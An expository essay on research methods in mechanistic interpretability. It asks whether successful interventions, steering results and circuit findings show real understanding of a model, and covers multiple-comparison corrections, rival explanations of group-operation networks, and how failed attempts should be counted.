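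*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared the effects of learned directions with the effect of copying the entire state at the same place in the network. Copying the entire state involves no search, so it shows what the network passes on from that place. When researchers divide a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of the parts add up approximately to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect, as when +3 and −2 add up to +1. A search that rewards larger effects will tend to select such parts.

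Across six small language models, copying a direction found by DAS had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places, or about 90%. In one example, the input was a film review containing the word "cherished". Copying the whole state at that word, in one layer, moved the model's verdict on the film 9% as far as replacing the entire review would have, while copying only the learned direction moved it 86% as far. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the whole state's effect, their effects were close to it, so most of the excess came from the search's training objective.

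They also found 4,300 places where the learned direction had a significant effect but copying the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the same layer. Half of these effects were below 4% of the effect of changing the whole input, and 90% were below 43%. So in these models, the search routinely exaggerated effects but only occasionally produced a large one where the network had none.

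The comparison would not detect the misleading direction in the toy network, whose effect is exactly as large as that of the whole state. A larger effect also doesn't prove that a direction is spurious. Makelov and colleagues found another direction for the order of the names, in the model's shared running sum, and other experiments supported it. This direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

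Some evidence also suggests that DAS finds things other methods miss. In *MIB*, a benchmark covering four tasks and five models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that DAS was better than the other methods they compared at locating the variables in a hypothesised algorithm. For the task with the two names, the benchmark includes a private test set with names that are absent from the public training and test data, the kind of change on which the flexible mappings failed. Tanyel and Ayvaz would still ask how much of any method's lead comes from better localisation and how much from a search that rewards large effects.

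### Many reasonable ways to find one circuit

Researchers also choose how to set up an automated search, which adds to the problem. Ajay Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* measures how much these choices matter. Mahale was thinking of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies to document how high-risk systems work. Such documents would be of little use if two competent analysts with the same model and software reached different conclusions.

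Mahale searched GPT-2 small for the circuit that performs the task with the two names, trying every combination of options for seven choices. These included the search method, how to ablate components, the measure of success and the threshold for circuit size. Every option came from a published implementation. Before the main run, Mahale wrote two abstracts, one for each possible outcome, so that neither could be presented as a surprise.

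The plan contained 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. The threshold rule accepted no circuit in 8,279 of these. The other 7,561 each produced one circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers of the model, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed, based on how many components it involved.

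Two combinations chosen at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. With nine possible claims, the maximum is about 89%. The most common claims were a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1% of results) and a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%). In the median pair of circuits, only 4% of the connections that appeared in either circuit appeared in both.

Mahale compared the circuits' answers on individual examples to test whether they were doing the same job in different ways, which would make the disagreement less worrying. The circuits agreed about 60% of the time, hardly more than chance would produce given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

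Standardising the choices would help only partly. The measure of success influenced the claims most, but combinations that used the same measure still disagreed 59.4% of the time. Circuit size mattered more. When Mahale removed size from the claims and compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the rate fell to 27.1%. The remaining disagreements were about where in the model the behaviour takes place.

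Mahale also compared the results with random circuits of matching sizes. Overall, the discovered circuits disagreed more than the random ones (73.2% against 67.7%), but this comparison is misleading because it mixes circuits of very different sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones gave different claims 27.5% of the time and the random ones 42.3%. The search was therefore finding something about the model. But the advantage is not the same at every size:

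| Connections in circuit | Disagreement among discovered circuits | Disagreement among random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 50 | 46% | 73% |
| 200 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 57% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

The reversal at 500 to 2,000 connections is partly an artefact, because a large random circuit touches nearly every component of the model and so almost always produces the same claim. This agreement does not show that the claim is accurate. The overall advantage of the discovered circuits comes mostly from the smallest ones, since a third of all the claims were about circuits with ten connections.

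The study measures disagreement rather than error, so the 73.2% is not a rate of false discoveries. Some of the settings may be much better than others, and Mahale did not try to identify the correct circuit. But the results show how easily an analyst could find support for a favoured idea. About 48% of the claims placed the circuit in the early layers and 44% in the late layers. By the formula for repeated attempts, an analyst who drew five of these results at random would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one early circuit and a 94% chance of at least one late circuit. A paper that presented only the preferred result would look respectable, because published work has used every setting behind it.

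These figures come from one small model and one task, and they depend on Mahale's way of turning circuits into claims. Moving the boundaries between size categories changed the disagreement rate only slightly, to between 70% and 77%, but leaving size out of the claims reduced it to 57%. The threshold rule also rejected far more circuits under some measures of success than others, so one of the four measures accounted for 52% of the claims instead of a quarter. Mahale registered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

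### Making a result pay for its search

When a search consists of separate tests, statisticians have standard ways to correct for their number. Suppose the honesty team calculates a p-value for each of its thirty vectors. The five smallest are .0001, .0008, .004, .006 and .03, and the rest are above .05. Without a correction, five vectors pass at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

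.05 / 30 ≈ .0017

Only two vectors pass a test that limits the chance of any false positive to 5%. That test may be too strict for a team that only wants a shortlist.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank i with i × .05 / 30. The fourth, .006, is below its threshold of .0067, but the fifth, .03, is above its threshold of .0083. Four vectors pass. Tanyel and Ayvaz used this kind of correction when they counted the places where DAS exceeded the whole state.

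Both corrections require the number of tests, so a team has to disclose it. They are much less useful when an algorithm has adjusted one direction thousands of times. Successive versions are nearly identical, so counting each as a separate test would make the correction far too strict, and there is no obvious smaller number to use instead.

Researchers who worked with probes faced this problem earlier, and Sutter and colleagues review several of their solutions. One is the control task, from Hewitt and Liang in 2019, in which researchers assign every word an arbitrary label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise. Selectivity is the real score minus the control score. A probe that scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on arbitrary labels is less impressive than one that scores 94% and 60%.

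CausalGym, a benchmark of interpretability methods on grammatical tasks, also applied control tasks to DAS. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, DAS's raw scores were typically two to three times as high as those from copying the whole state. With the control scores subtracted, DAS was ahead on the median task in only the two smallest of the nine models. However, a control task corrects the score for a whole task, and researchers cannot use it to determine whether the effect at one particular place is real.

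Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, directly penalises a probe's complexity. It measures how many bits are needed to send a list of labels to someone who already has the network's activations. Sending 1,000 yes-or-no labels without any help takes 1,000 bits. If a simple probe takes 100 bits to describe and correcting its mistakes takes another 300, the total is 400, so the activations evidently contain useful information about the labels in an accessible form. A probe that memorises every label makes no mistakes, but describing it might take 1,000 bits, as many as sending the labels without it.

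A similar penalty for complexity would have made the experiments with flexible mappings much less puzzling. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer mapping achieved nearly perfect accuracy before any training. By the end of training, a one-layer mapping was enough. The trained and untrained models match the algorithm equally well if judged only by their best accuracy, but the untrained model needs a more complex mapping to do so. Sutter and colleagues, however, see no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity.

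Repeating the entire search on random networks avoids both problems. The search is run with the same number of tries and the same flexibility on the trained network and each random copy, so researchers don't have to count the tries or choose a penalty for complexity. This is a stronger test than comparing a discovered circuit with random circuits of the same size. That comparison corrects for size but not for the number of tries, because the discovered circuit is the best of many candidates and each random circuit is a single draw.

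Random weights are also a weak baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several others, including networks with only one block randomised, partly trained versions of the same network, and the original network with shuffled labels. Each tests something different, so researchers should say which they used. Some take very little computing power, even for large models.

No correction for the number of tries can distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, either 0 or 1, into two components and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only one of the components, whichever it is, reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. To discover that the network uses both, a researcher has to set each component to 1 separately while the input is 0 and see that the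 output changes each time.

Repeating a search also requires a fixed procedure. DAS has one, and the honesty team could also make and test thirty vectors in a random network. But the team could not repeat the decisions that led to those thirty, such as dropping an earlier set of prompts because the results looked unpromising or changing the measure of honesty after a week of poor results. Readers can account for those decisions only if the team reports them.

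## Whether a high hit rate shows understanding

A team can correct for its search, test on new material and still be wrong about the mechanism, because a different mechanism would have produced the same results. Researchers may also know a good deal about a model's internals and still fail to make it behave as they want.

### An algorithm whose predictions came true

The clearest case of misleading hits comes from small networks that learned to combine shuffles. A row of five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, counting the one that moves nothing. Doing one shuffle and then another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to name that single shuffle when given the other two. Mathematicians call a set whose members combine in this way a group. The team studied seven groups, including addition on a clock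 face with 113 hours.

Each member of a group can be replaced by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. A set of matrices like this is called a representation. Starting from an idea of Sam Marks's, Nanda worked out how a network could use one. It would turn the shuffles a and b into matrices, multiply them, and give every possible answer c a score:

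score of c = trace of ρ(a) × ρ(b) × ρ(c⁻¹)

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c, and the trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, undoing it cancels the other two shuffles, and the trace is as large as it can be. On a clock face the matrices are rotations, and in the simplest case the score is twice the cosine of the angle between a + b and c, which is highest when the angle is zero.

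Nanda had come up with the algorithm before the team gathered its key evidence, and that evidence looked excellent. In the main network for five-card shuffles, two representations (sets of matrices) accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores of all 120 answers. When the team kept only that part of the scores, the network's loss (a measure of error that is zero for a perfect model) fell by 70%. The input weights for the two shuffles consisted almost entirely of entries from those matrices.

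The interventions also worked. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the larger representation's matrix for the combined shuffle raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 expected from guessing. Removing parts that the algorithm did not use made no difference. Chughtai and colleagues then examined 56 networks, covering seven groups and two architectures, and concluded that all implemented the algorithm.

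One of the team's expectations, that networks would favour representations with small matrices, turned out to be wrong. Five-card shuffles have two representations with four-by-four matrices, so networks should have learned these about equally often. Instead, they learned one much more often than the other, and they sometimes learned representations with larger matrices. The paper reports this but does not explain it.

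### A second explanation with a perfect record

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. In their account, each neuron checks a simple fact, such as whether card 1 has ended up in the last position, and the network never multiplies matrices.

The first shuffle puts card 1 in one of five positions, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 accordingly. The second shuffle moves a card from one of those positions to the last one, and the neuron receives the opposite number (−4, −2, 0, 2 or 4). The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the positions match, which means that card 1 is now last. Neurons in these networks output positive sums unchanged and turn negative ones into zero (ReLU), so any nonzero output from this neuron means that card 1 is *not* last. A second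 neuron with the signs reversed is active when the first neuron's sum is negative, and enough such pairs rule out every wrong answer.

The set of all shuffles that put card 1 last is a coset. Stander and colleagues found that the responses of more than 99% of neurons depended at least partly on cosets. They then tested their account by making several changes to 128 networks.

| Change to the network | What the coset account predicts | Average accuracy afterwards |
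|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sign of both numbers | No harm, because matching numbers still cancel | 100% |
| Reverse the sign of only one | Failure, because they no longer cancel | 0% |
| Swap the weights that read the two shuffles | Failure, because each stores different facts | 1% |
| Pass on the size of every sum, ignoring its sign | No harm, because one neuron can now do the work of two | 100% |

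The last change also reduced the average loss from about two in a million to less than one in a trillion. The matrix algorithm gives no reason to expect this. The team also found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the trivial case of one-by-one matrices, which only record whether a shuffle is odd or even.

### How both explanations could fit

The two accounts sound very different, but for five-card shuffles they predict nearly the same scores. For the four-by-four representation that the networks usually learned, the trace has a simple meaning:

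trace = (number of cards that the candidate answer puts in the right position) − 1

The right answer scores 4, an answer with two cards swapped scores 2, and an answer with every card misplaced scores −1. A network would produce these scores whether it multiplied matrices or counted correctly placed cards, so finding them in the output could not show which method it used.

The ablations had the same weakness. Apart from a constant, the entries of the four-by-four matrices contain the same information as a list of which card went where, so removing that information from the hidden layer would break either mechanism.

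Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both explanations were incomplete. They repeated the coset interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not be right, and got results in the same direction. So the perfect record in the table was also weaker evidence than it looked.

Wu and colleagues' account combines the two earlier ones. The matrices of a representation can rearrange a small set of points among themselves, as rotating or reflecting a tetrahedron rearranges its four corners. The usual representation of five-card shuffles has five such points, evenly spaced in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points, and the network needs neurons for every pair. Wu and colleagues proved that any neuron whose weights fit both earlier descriptions must have this structure.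 The earlier teams had each found a real property of single neurons but had not worked out exactly how the neurons combined to give an answer.

The new account also explained the first study's failed expectation, which was evidence of structure that the study's many hits had not revealed. The representation that networks preferred needs only five points, and therefore 25 pairs. The one they neglected has matrices of the same size but needs at least ten points, and therefore 100 pairs.

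The first study did provide some understanding of its networks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single representation. The proof is about networks that square each sum instead of applying ReLU, so it does not settle how the original networks computed their answers. But it supports the first study's claim that representations matter. The first study had tested that claim well, but its claim about matrix multiplication needed a different test.

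### Information that researchers could read but not use

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026), a study of medical triage, shows that finding information inside a model may give little control over the model. The study used 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model, flagged only 65 of the 144. Yet when a probe trained on the model's activations was given one hazardous case and one harmless one, it scored the hazardous case higher 98.2% of the time.

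The team tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computation through thousands of labelled medical concepts that researchers can adjust. The other three used Qwen.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Suppressing random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
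| Setting 20 hazard-related features to the levels seen in correct detections | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching along a "correction" direction, at the highest strength | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a steering vector, at the highest strength | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best method fixed only 24% of the missed hazards. That figure may overstate the method's success, because the team built the steering vector from the same cases it used to test it, and the table does not count new false alarms on harmless cases. The team also ran out of computing time before comparing the vector with a random direction at the highest strength. At half that strength, the vector did clearly better than a random direction, which corrected three cases and spoiled nine.

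Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its behavior. This figure is probably too large. They subtract the share of hazards flagged from a score for ranking pairs of cases, which is a different quantity. The program that read the model's answers also relied on a keyword list, and a refined version raised the measured share of hazards flagged from 45% to 73%.

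The probe could also have separated many of the cases by whether they were invented or real. A physician had written 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A probe that detected only this difference would score about 83%, the average of 132/144 and 188/256. The actual probe did much better, so it presumably detected something about the hazards themselves, but its score overstates how much.

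Some of the failed corrections suggest that the researchers did not know how the model reached its answers. Suppressing random concepts did about as well as suppressing the relevant ones, and either way, at least as many good answers were lost as bad ones were fixed.

Other failures may have come from poor tools. The 20 features came from a sparse autoencoder that the team trained on just these 400 cases, because none was available for Qwen. About 1,455 of the autoencoder's 16,384 features were active on a typical token, although a sparse autoencoder is meant to describe each token with only a few. The intervention also changed only one layer, and the team suspects that later layers compensated for the change.

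The results can't separate these explanations, because the study measured control and not prediction. A doctor may accurately predict the course of an illness but have no treatment for it. In Steerling-8B, 99.92% of the concept activations were close to zero, so the model was hardly using its concepts. A researcher who knew this beforehand could have predicted that adjusting the relevant concepts would work no better than adjusting random ones, and would have been right each time a correction failed. To find out whether a team lacks understanding or only a good tool, somebody has to ask the team to predict the effect of each intervention in advance.

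### The same methods, from 90% to zero

A method's success rate also depends heavily on what researchers ask it to change. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RealControlBench*, tested whether steering could make models follow five simple rules without being told about them. One rule was to write only in lowercase, and another was to end with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!". A response counted only if it also made sense and answered the question. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

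| Rule | No intervention | Best steering method | Asking in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase only | 0% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| One sentence | 0% | 71% | 94% |
| No commas | 0% | 31% | 95% |
| End with a question | 16% | 15.5% | 94% |
| End with the fixed sentence | 0% | 0% | 97.5% |

A team that studied only lowercase writing could report a success rate of almost 90%. If it studied all five rules with the same method and model, its average would be about 39%, but its understanding would be the same. The 15.5% for ending with a question isn't even a partial success, because the model did slightly better without the intervention. These figures may also be a little too high, because Cai and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each rule using the same 200 questions they used to measure the results.

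The benchmark shows a similar result to the clinical one, on a smaller scale. One of its methods looks for attention heads whose activations reveal whether the prompt contains an instruction, then steers those heads. For the fixed ending, probes on 650 of the model's 1,152 heads classified all 40 validation examples correctly, but steering the 48 heads the method selected never produced that ending. The probes may have detected only the wording of the instruction, which would be easy to read from many places in the model.

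A success rate can also change because the tools change. In March 2025, Anthropic's researchers found their diagrams useful for about a quarter of prompts. The diagrams showed how features influenced one another, but they treated the model's attention as given and did not explain why a head attended to one word and not another. If that was the interesting part of a prompt, the diagram would fail however well the researchers understood the rest. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* extended the method by breaking down a head's attention to a word into contributions from pairs of features. If the new diagrams explained half of all prompts, the tool would be much improved, but the higher rate would still not measure how well anyone could predict the effect of a new intervention.

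### Comparing the team with an outsider

The results in the last column of the benchmark table require no knowledge of the model's internals, since anyone can ask the model for lowercase text. This suggests that before a hit rate can count as evidence of understanding, it needs to be compared with how well someone could do without ever looking inside the model.

Suppose a team predicts what will happen when it ablates each of 100 attention heads. In 80 cases the model's answer stays the same, and in 20 it changes. An outsider who knows only that most single heads make little difference predicts "no change" every time and is right 80 times. The team bases its predictions on a detailed circuit diagram, but they are the same as the outsider's. Its 80% hit rate is therefore no evidence that the diagram is right, because the team could have done just as well without it.

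A simple way to allow for this is to ask how much of the outsider's error the team has removed:

improvement = (team's hit rate − outsider's hit rate) / (1 − outsider's hit rate)

If an outsider is right 80% of the time, a team that is also right 80% of the time scores zero on this measure, and a team that is right 90% of the time has removed half of the outsider's errors. A third team that is right 60% of the time on harder interventions, where the outsider is right only 20% of the time, has also removed half of the outsider's errors, even though its hit rate is the lowest of the three.

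This formula can miss real knowledge, though. Suppose a second team names 20 heads that it thinks will matter, and ten of them do. Its predictions are correct for those ten and for 70 of the heads that make no difference, so it also has 80 hits.

| Forecaster | Changes predicted correctly (of 20) | Non-changes predicted correctly (of 80) | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0 | 80 | 80% |
| First team | 0 | 80 | 80% |
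| Second team | 10 | 70 | 80% |

Someone picking 20 heads at random would find about four that mattered, and ten or more only about once in 1,500 tries, so the second team evidently knows something. Scoring probabilities would reveal this, although counting simple hits does not. Suppose the outsider gives every head a 20% chance of mattering, while the team gives 50% to the heads it named and 12.5% to the others. The outsider's Brier score is then 0.16 and the team's is 0.1375, where lower is better.

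Always predicting "no change" is easy to beat in many experiments, so a better outsider to compare a team with would be someone who has used the model for months or has read the results of similar experiments. In RealControlBench, for example, the four main steering methods worked best for lowercase at the latest of the three layers tried, and at the same strength, in all three models. A reader who had seen the results for two of the models could have predicted the best setting for the third without knowing why it worked. If a team's predictions are no better than that reader's, they are probably based on the same regularity.

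Beating the outsider shows that looking inside the model helped, but not that the team has found the mechanism. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, for example, Li and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on an artificial classification task and tested them on inputs unlike the training data. The models had learned different rules, and their attention patterns on ordinary inputs helped predict which rule each would follow on the new ones. Models whose attention followed the nested structure of the input tended to apply a rule based on that structure, even when ablations showed that the rule did not depend on those attention patterns.

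Someone who wanted to know how a model would behave on unfamiliar inputs could reasonably rely on the predictions in that study, as sailors relied on a falling barometer before anyone could explain storms. But the predictions would be a poor guide to what happens when a researcher changes the attention patterns directly.

### Tests on which rival explanations disagree

A team that claims to know the mechanism should therefore be tested on interventions where other plausible mechanisms would produce different results. Nanda similarly says in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* that a good experiment's results vary a lot depending on which hypothesis is true.

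The likelihood ratio shows why. Suppose two explanations each give an intervention a 90% chance of succeeding. A success then favours neither, and ten such successes still favour neither:

(0.90 / 0.90)^10 = 1

Now suppose the first explanation gives another intervention a 90% chance of succeeding and the second gives it 30%. One success favours the first explanation by 3 to 1, and two independent successes favour it by 9 to 1. A team with two hits of this kind has better evidence for its mechanism than a team with ten of the other kind. Those ten hits may still be good evidence against a third explanation, or against the idea that the network has no structure.

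This is roughly what happened with the shuffles. The first study offered four kinds of evidence, from the outputs, weights, neurons and ablations, but nearly all of it tested whether the network contained information about certain representations. A network using cosets would contain that information too. Nanda suggests judging whether two experiments are different by how well the result of one predicts the result of the other. By that standard, the four kinds of evidence were less varied than they seemed. Ignoring the sign of each neuron's sum was a better test, because only one of the two explanations gave any reason to expect an improvement.

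A team can design such a test only if it has thought of the rival explanation, and the coset account did not exist when the first study appeared. Two other checks help with rivals nobody has thought of. One is to repeat the interventions on a network where the explanation is known to be false, as Wu and colleagues did.

Another way to test an explanation is to use it to prove something about the network. Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network. The simplest such program runs the network on all 14,400 possible inputs, each a pair of five-card shuffles. A program based on a good explanation should be able to skip most of those runs, but it has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out, which weakens the guarantee.

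The team tested this on 100 networks, all with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy. Checking every pair took an average of 2.20 seconds per network. The program based on the team's own explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but it gave no guarantee for about half. When the team examined those failures, it found that many of the networks differed from its explanation in ways it had not noticed, although they all fitted both earlier descriptions of single neurons. The program based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network.

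A weak guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, since the program may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The method is also much harder to apply to a language model, which has far too many possible inputs to check and no complete mathematical description of its task. But on these small networks it exposed gaps that a long run of successful interventions had missed, and Wu and colleagues therefore claimed to understand only about half of the networks they had trained.

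## What a failed attempt shows, and how attempts can be counted

A failed intervention can mislead as easily as a successful one, so researchers need some idea of why it failed before they can treat it as evidence about understanding. To calculate a hit rate, they also have to decide what counts as one attempt.

### Four reasons for a miss

An intervention may fail because the hypothesis behind it is wrong. It can also fail when the hypothesis is correct, if the researchers choose a bad setting (such as the wrong layer or strength), if their code or measurements are faulty, or if the model cannot do what they are trying to make it do. Nanda's remark about incompetence and bad luck covers bad settings and faulty code or measurements, but not a skill the model lacks, because steering cannot supply that skill however competent or lucky the researcher is.

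Suppose that a correct hypothesis produces a hit only when the setting, the tools and the model are all adequate, and that these three conditions are independent:

P(hit if the hypothesis is right) = P(good setting) × P(working tools) × P(able model)

If the three probabilities are 40%, 90% and 50%, a correct hypothesis produces a hit only 18% of the time. Even if wrong hypotheses never produce hits, a miss is then only 1 / (1 − 0.18), or about 1.2, times as likely when the hypothesis is wrong as when it is correct.

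The team can learn more from a miss by ruling out other explanations for it. It could confirm that the model can do the task when given an ordinary prompt, and test its code on an effect that other researchers have already established. It could also try enough settings to have a 90% chance of including a good one. A miss would then be 10 times as likely if the hypothesis were wrong as if it were right. But trying more settings also gives a wrong hypothesis more chances of a lucky hit.

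Actual failures have equally mixed causes. In *RECLAIM* (2026), four language models made a total of 400 attempts to reproduce claims from machine-learning papers. Another language model read the records and gave each run one main label, so the categories are approximate.

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent reproduced the claim | 72 |
| It ran the experiment, but the result fell outside the accepted range | 76 |
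| It ran the wrong experiment or measured the wrong thing | 84 |
| It reimplemented the method but did not check the result | 63 |
| It failed to build the software, launch an experiment or produce a number | 68 |
| It repeated a number supplied with the paper's files | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The agents succeeded in 18% of all runs, which is a reasonable measure of how good they are at reproducing research. If only the first two rows count as real tests of the claims, the agents succeeded in 72 of 148 runs, or 49%. That figure is closer to a measure of how well the claims held up, although some of the 76 misses may also have come from poor settings.

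### The hour spent looking for French

After the maze project, Alex Turner's team tried steering GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers. To make its output more loving, the team ran the model separately on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They multiplied the difference by five and added it to the model's activations while it continued the words "I hate you because". The model produced a compliment instead of an insult.

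The team disclosed that it generated three completions for most examples and showed the best. For the opening example it showed the best of thirty, because it wanted a striking change of mood without profanity. If a vector produced a convincing completion only 10% of the time, three tries would yield at least one 27% of the time, and thirty tries would do so 96% of the time. But we can't tell from these completion counts how many vectors the team tried before finding one worth showing.

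The team also published a list of additions that failed. In one case, a vector that worked with capitalised words did almost nothing with the same words in lower case. The team checked whether the lower-case vector was too small, found that it was not, and left the failure unexplained. In another case, the team could not get the model to follow a conditional instruction about what to say after the word "goose".

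The most instructive failure was an attempt to find a vector that would make the model speak French. The team searched by hand for about an hour, although its successful vectors had usually taken a few minutes each. When it tried subtracting "My name is" from "Je m'appelle", the model continued in English and described an "appelle" as a mare. The team said it might have missed something straightforward.

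A reader tried the problem on GPT-2-small, using sentences that began in English and switched to French at different points. Adding activations from these sentences made the model produce something resembling French. A member of Turner's team then tried the same additions on GPT-2-XL, and they pushed that model towards French as well.

But neither model wrote coherent French. The reader had also given the unmodified GPT-2-small a French translation of the prompt, and it continued in a jumble of French and Spanish. The team member found GPT-2-XL's French poor with or without steering, and thought neither model could do anything complicated in French.

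So the original attempt failed for at least two reasons. The vector was poorly chosen, and the model could barely do the task. The failure was almost no evidence about whether GPT-2-XL represents the choice of language internally, or about how well the team understood the model. If the team had first prompted the model in French, they would have quickly learned that fluent French was too much to expect, and could have tried to make the model switch languages instead.

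Publishing the failure was still useful. It led someone outside the team to find a method the team had missed, and the exchange showed how much the model's own limits had contributed to the failure. Another reader suggested a different vector to try and remarked that people who only wanted to show off would not have mentioned the failure.

In a second entry on the list, which led to a different kind of correction, the team reported that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" worked less well. A reader compared the two versions without knowing which was which, and judged "Love" alone more loving in 15 trials and the pair more loving in 12, which is no real difference. A team member replied that the evidence for using pairs came from other words, early in testing, and that there was no experiment to cite. A record of those early attempts would have let readers check the general claim about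 pairs, which the published example alone could not support.

### A long search without a mechanism

Some researchers report failed interventions in much more detail. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) is about skills that work separately but not together. Each skill is a block of 20 learned vectors that the researchers place before the input. For example, one makes a model move the first digit of a number to the end, and another makes it swap neighbouring digits. The models' average accuracy was at most 7.6% when they had to apply two skills in a single call, but between 88% and 100% when they applied one skill, wrote down the result and then applied the other.

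The researchers then looked inside the models for the cause. They counted most of their results in cells, where a cell is one ordered pair of skills from one training run on one model.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy in activations from a run that worked, choosing the best place for each cell | Accuracy rose by at least 10 points in 19 of 30 cells |
| Copy them in at one fixed place per model | 7 of 39 cells beat every control |
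| Ablate the activations that best revealed the first skill | That skill still worked in 32 of 32 cells |
| Steer the activations | No cell recovered |
| Stop early layers from attending to the second skill | 0 of 22 cells recovered |
| Search the largest model for a single place that restores the answer | 1 of 8 cells, when the criterion was 4 |
| Search it for a band of layers that does so | 1 of 5 cells, when the criterion was 3 |

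The counts in the first two rows use different measures, so *When Skills Fail to Compose* warns against reading them as a success rate that fell from 63% to 18% once the researchers had to use the same place every time. The first count is based on the complete answers the models generated, and the second on a score for the first digit alone. Adding up the whole column to get one hit rate would make even less sense, because the cells also share skills and test items and so are not independent repetitions.

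The 19 successes are also less informative than they look. In 12 of them, the copied activations may have supplied the solution instead of repairing whatever had gone wrong, because they came from a run whose answer was enough to work out the correct one. In one case, that run had computed the opposite of the correct answer, digit by digit.

The researchers say that an unsuccessful search rules out only the interventions they tested. The cause might be spread over many components or lie somewhere they did not look, or their interventions might have poorly imitated what the model normally does. The table therefore doesn't rule out a local mechanism.

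The researchers also identified two tests that could not have answered the question. In one, they planned to block every later position from attending to the second skill, at every layer, to see whether the first skill would recover. Before running it, they realised that this would be equivalent to leaving an empty gap of the same length in the input, which they already knew destroyed the first skill. The first skill stayed lost in all 22 cells. They treated this as a check that their code worked, not as 22 failures, because the result could hardly have gone the other way.

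The other test was originally going to compare important attention heads with 100 random sets of heads. After correcting for nine skills, the smallest possible p-value would have been 9/101, or about .089, so every attempt would have missed the .05 threshold, whatever the model was doing. The researchers noticed this beforehand and increased the number of random sets to 400.

Their records also show a failure that came from the model. In one training run on the largest model, a skill for taking remainders was right only 3% of the time when used alone, which spoiled nine of the run's 27 pairs. Leaving out that run raised the model's accuracy over two calls from 88.2% to 98.1%. The researchers report both figures, so readers can judge the exclusion.

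### Whether 48 layers make 48 attempts

Turner's team also added a vector for weddings at each of GPT-2-XL's 48 layers in turn. This could count as one attempt or 48, depending on what the team had predicted. If it had predicted only that the vector would work at some layer, the sweep would test one hypothesis in 48 variants. If it had predicted the effect at every layer, there would be 48 predictions to score.

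For judging luck, the answer usually lies somewhere in between. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) uses the effective number of independent analyses, which is smaller than the number of tries when the tries resemble one another. This effective number replaces the number of tries in the earlier formula for the chance of at least one hit.

Suppose each layer has a 2% chance of looking convincing when there is nothing to find. If the 48 layers were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be 62%. If neighbouring layers were so alike that all 48 counted as only six independent tries, the chance would be 11%. If the team had tested a single layer chosen in advance, the chance would be 2%.

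Kamitani and Shirakawa want researchers to disclose this effective number along with the rule they used to select their result. But they admit that the number has no unique value unless it is clear which analyses the researchers could have tried. Two teams could estimate six and fifteen for the same sweep.

Graphing the results of a simple sweep makes the problem much smaller. Turner's team plotted the result for every layer. The vector made text about weddings more predictable to the model at every layer but the first, and between layers 10 and 17 it did so without making text about shipping less predictable. Readers can see that the effect did not depend on choosing one particular layer, without having to decide whether the sweep counts as one attempt or 48.

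Most projects are too varied to fit on one graph. A workable rule for them is to count hypotheses and variants separately:

- A hypothesis counts once, from the moment someone writes down the expected result, however many settings the team then tries.
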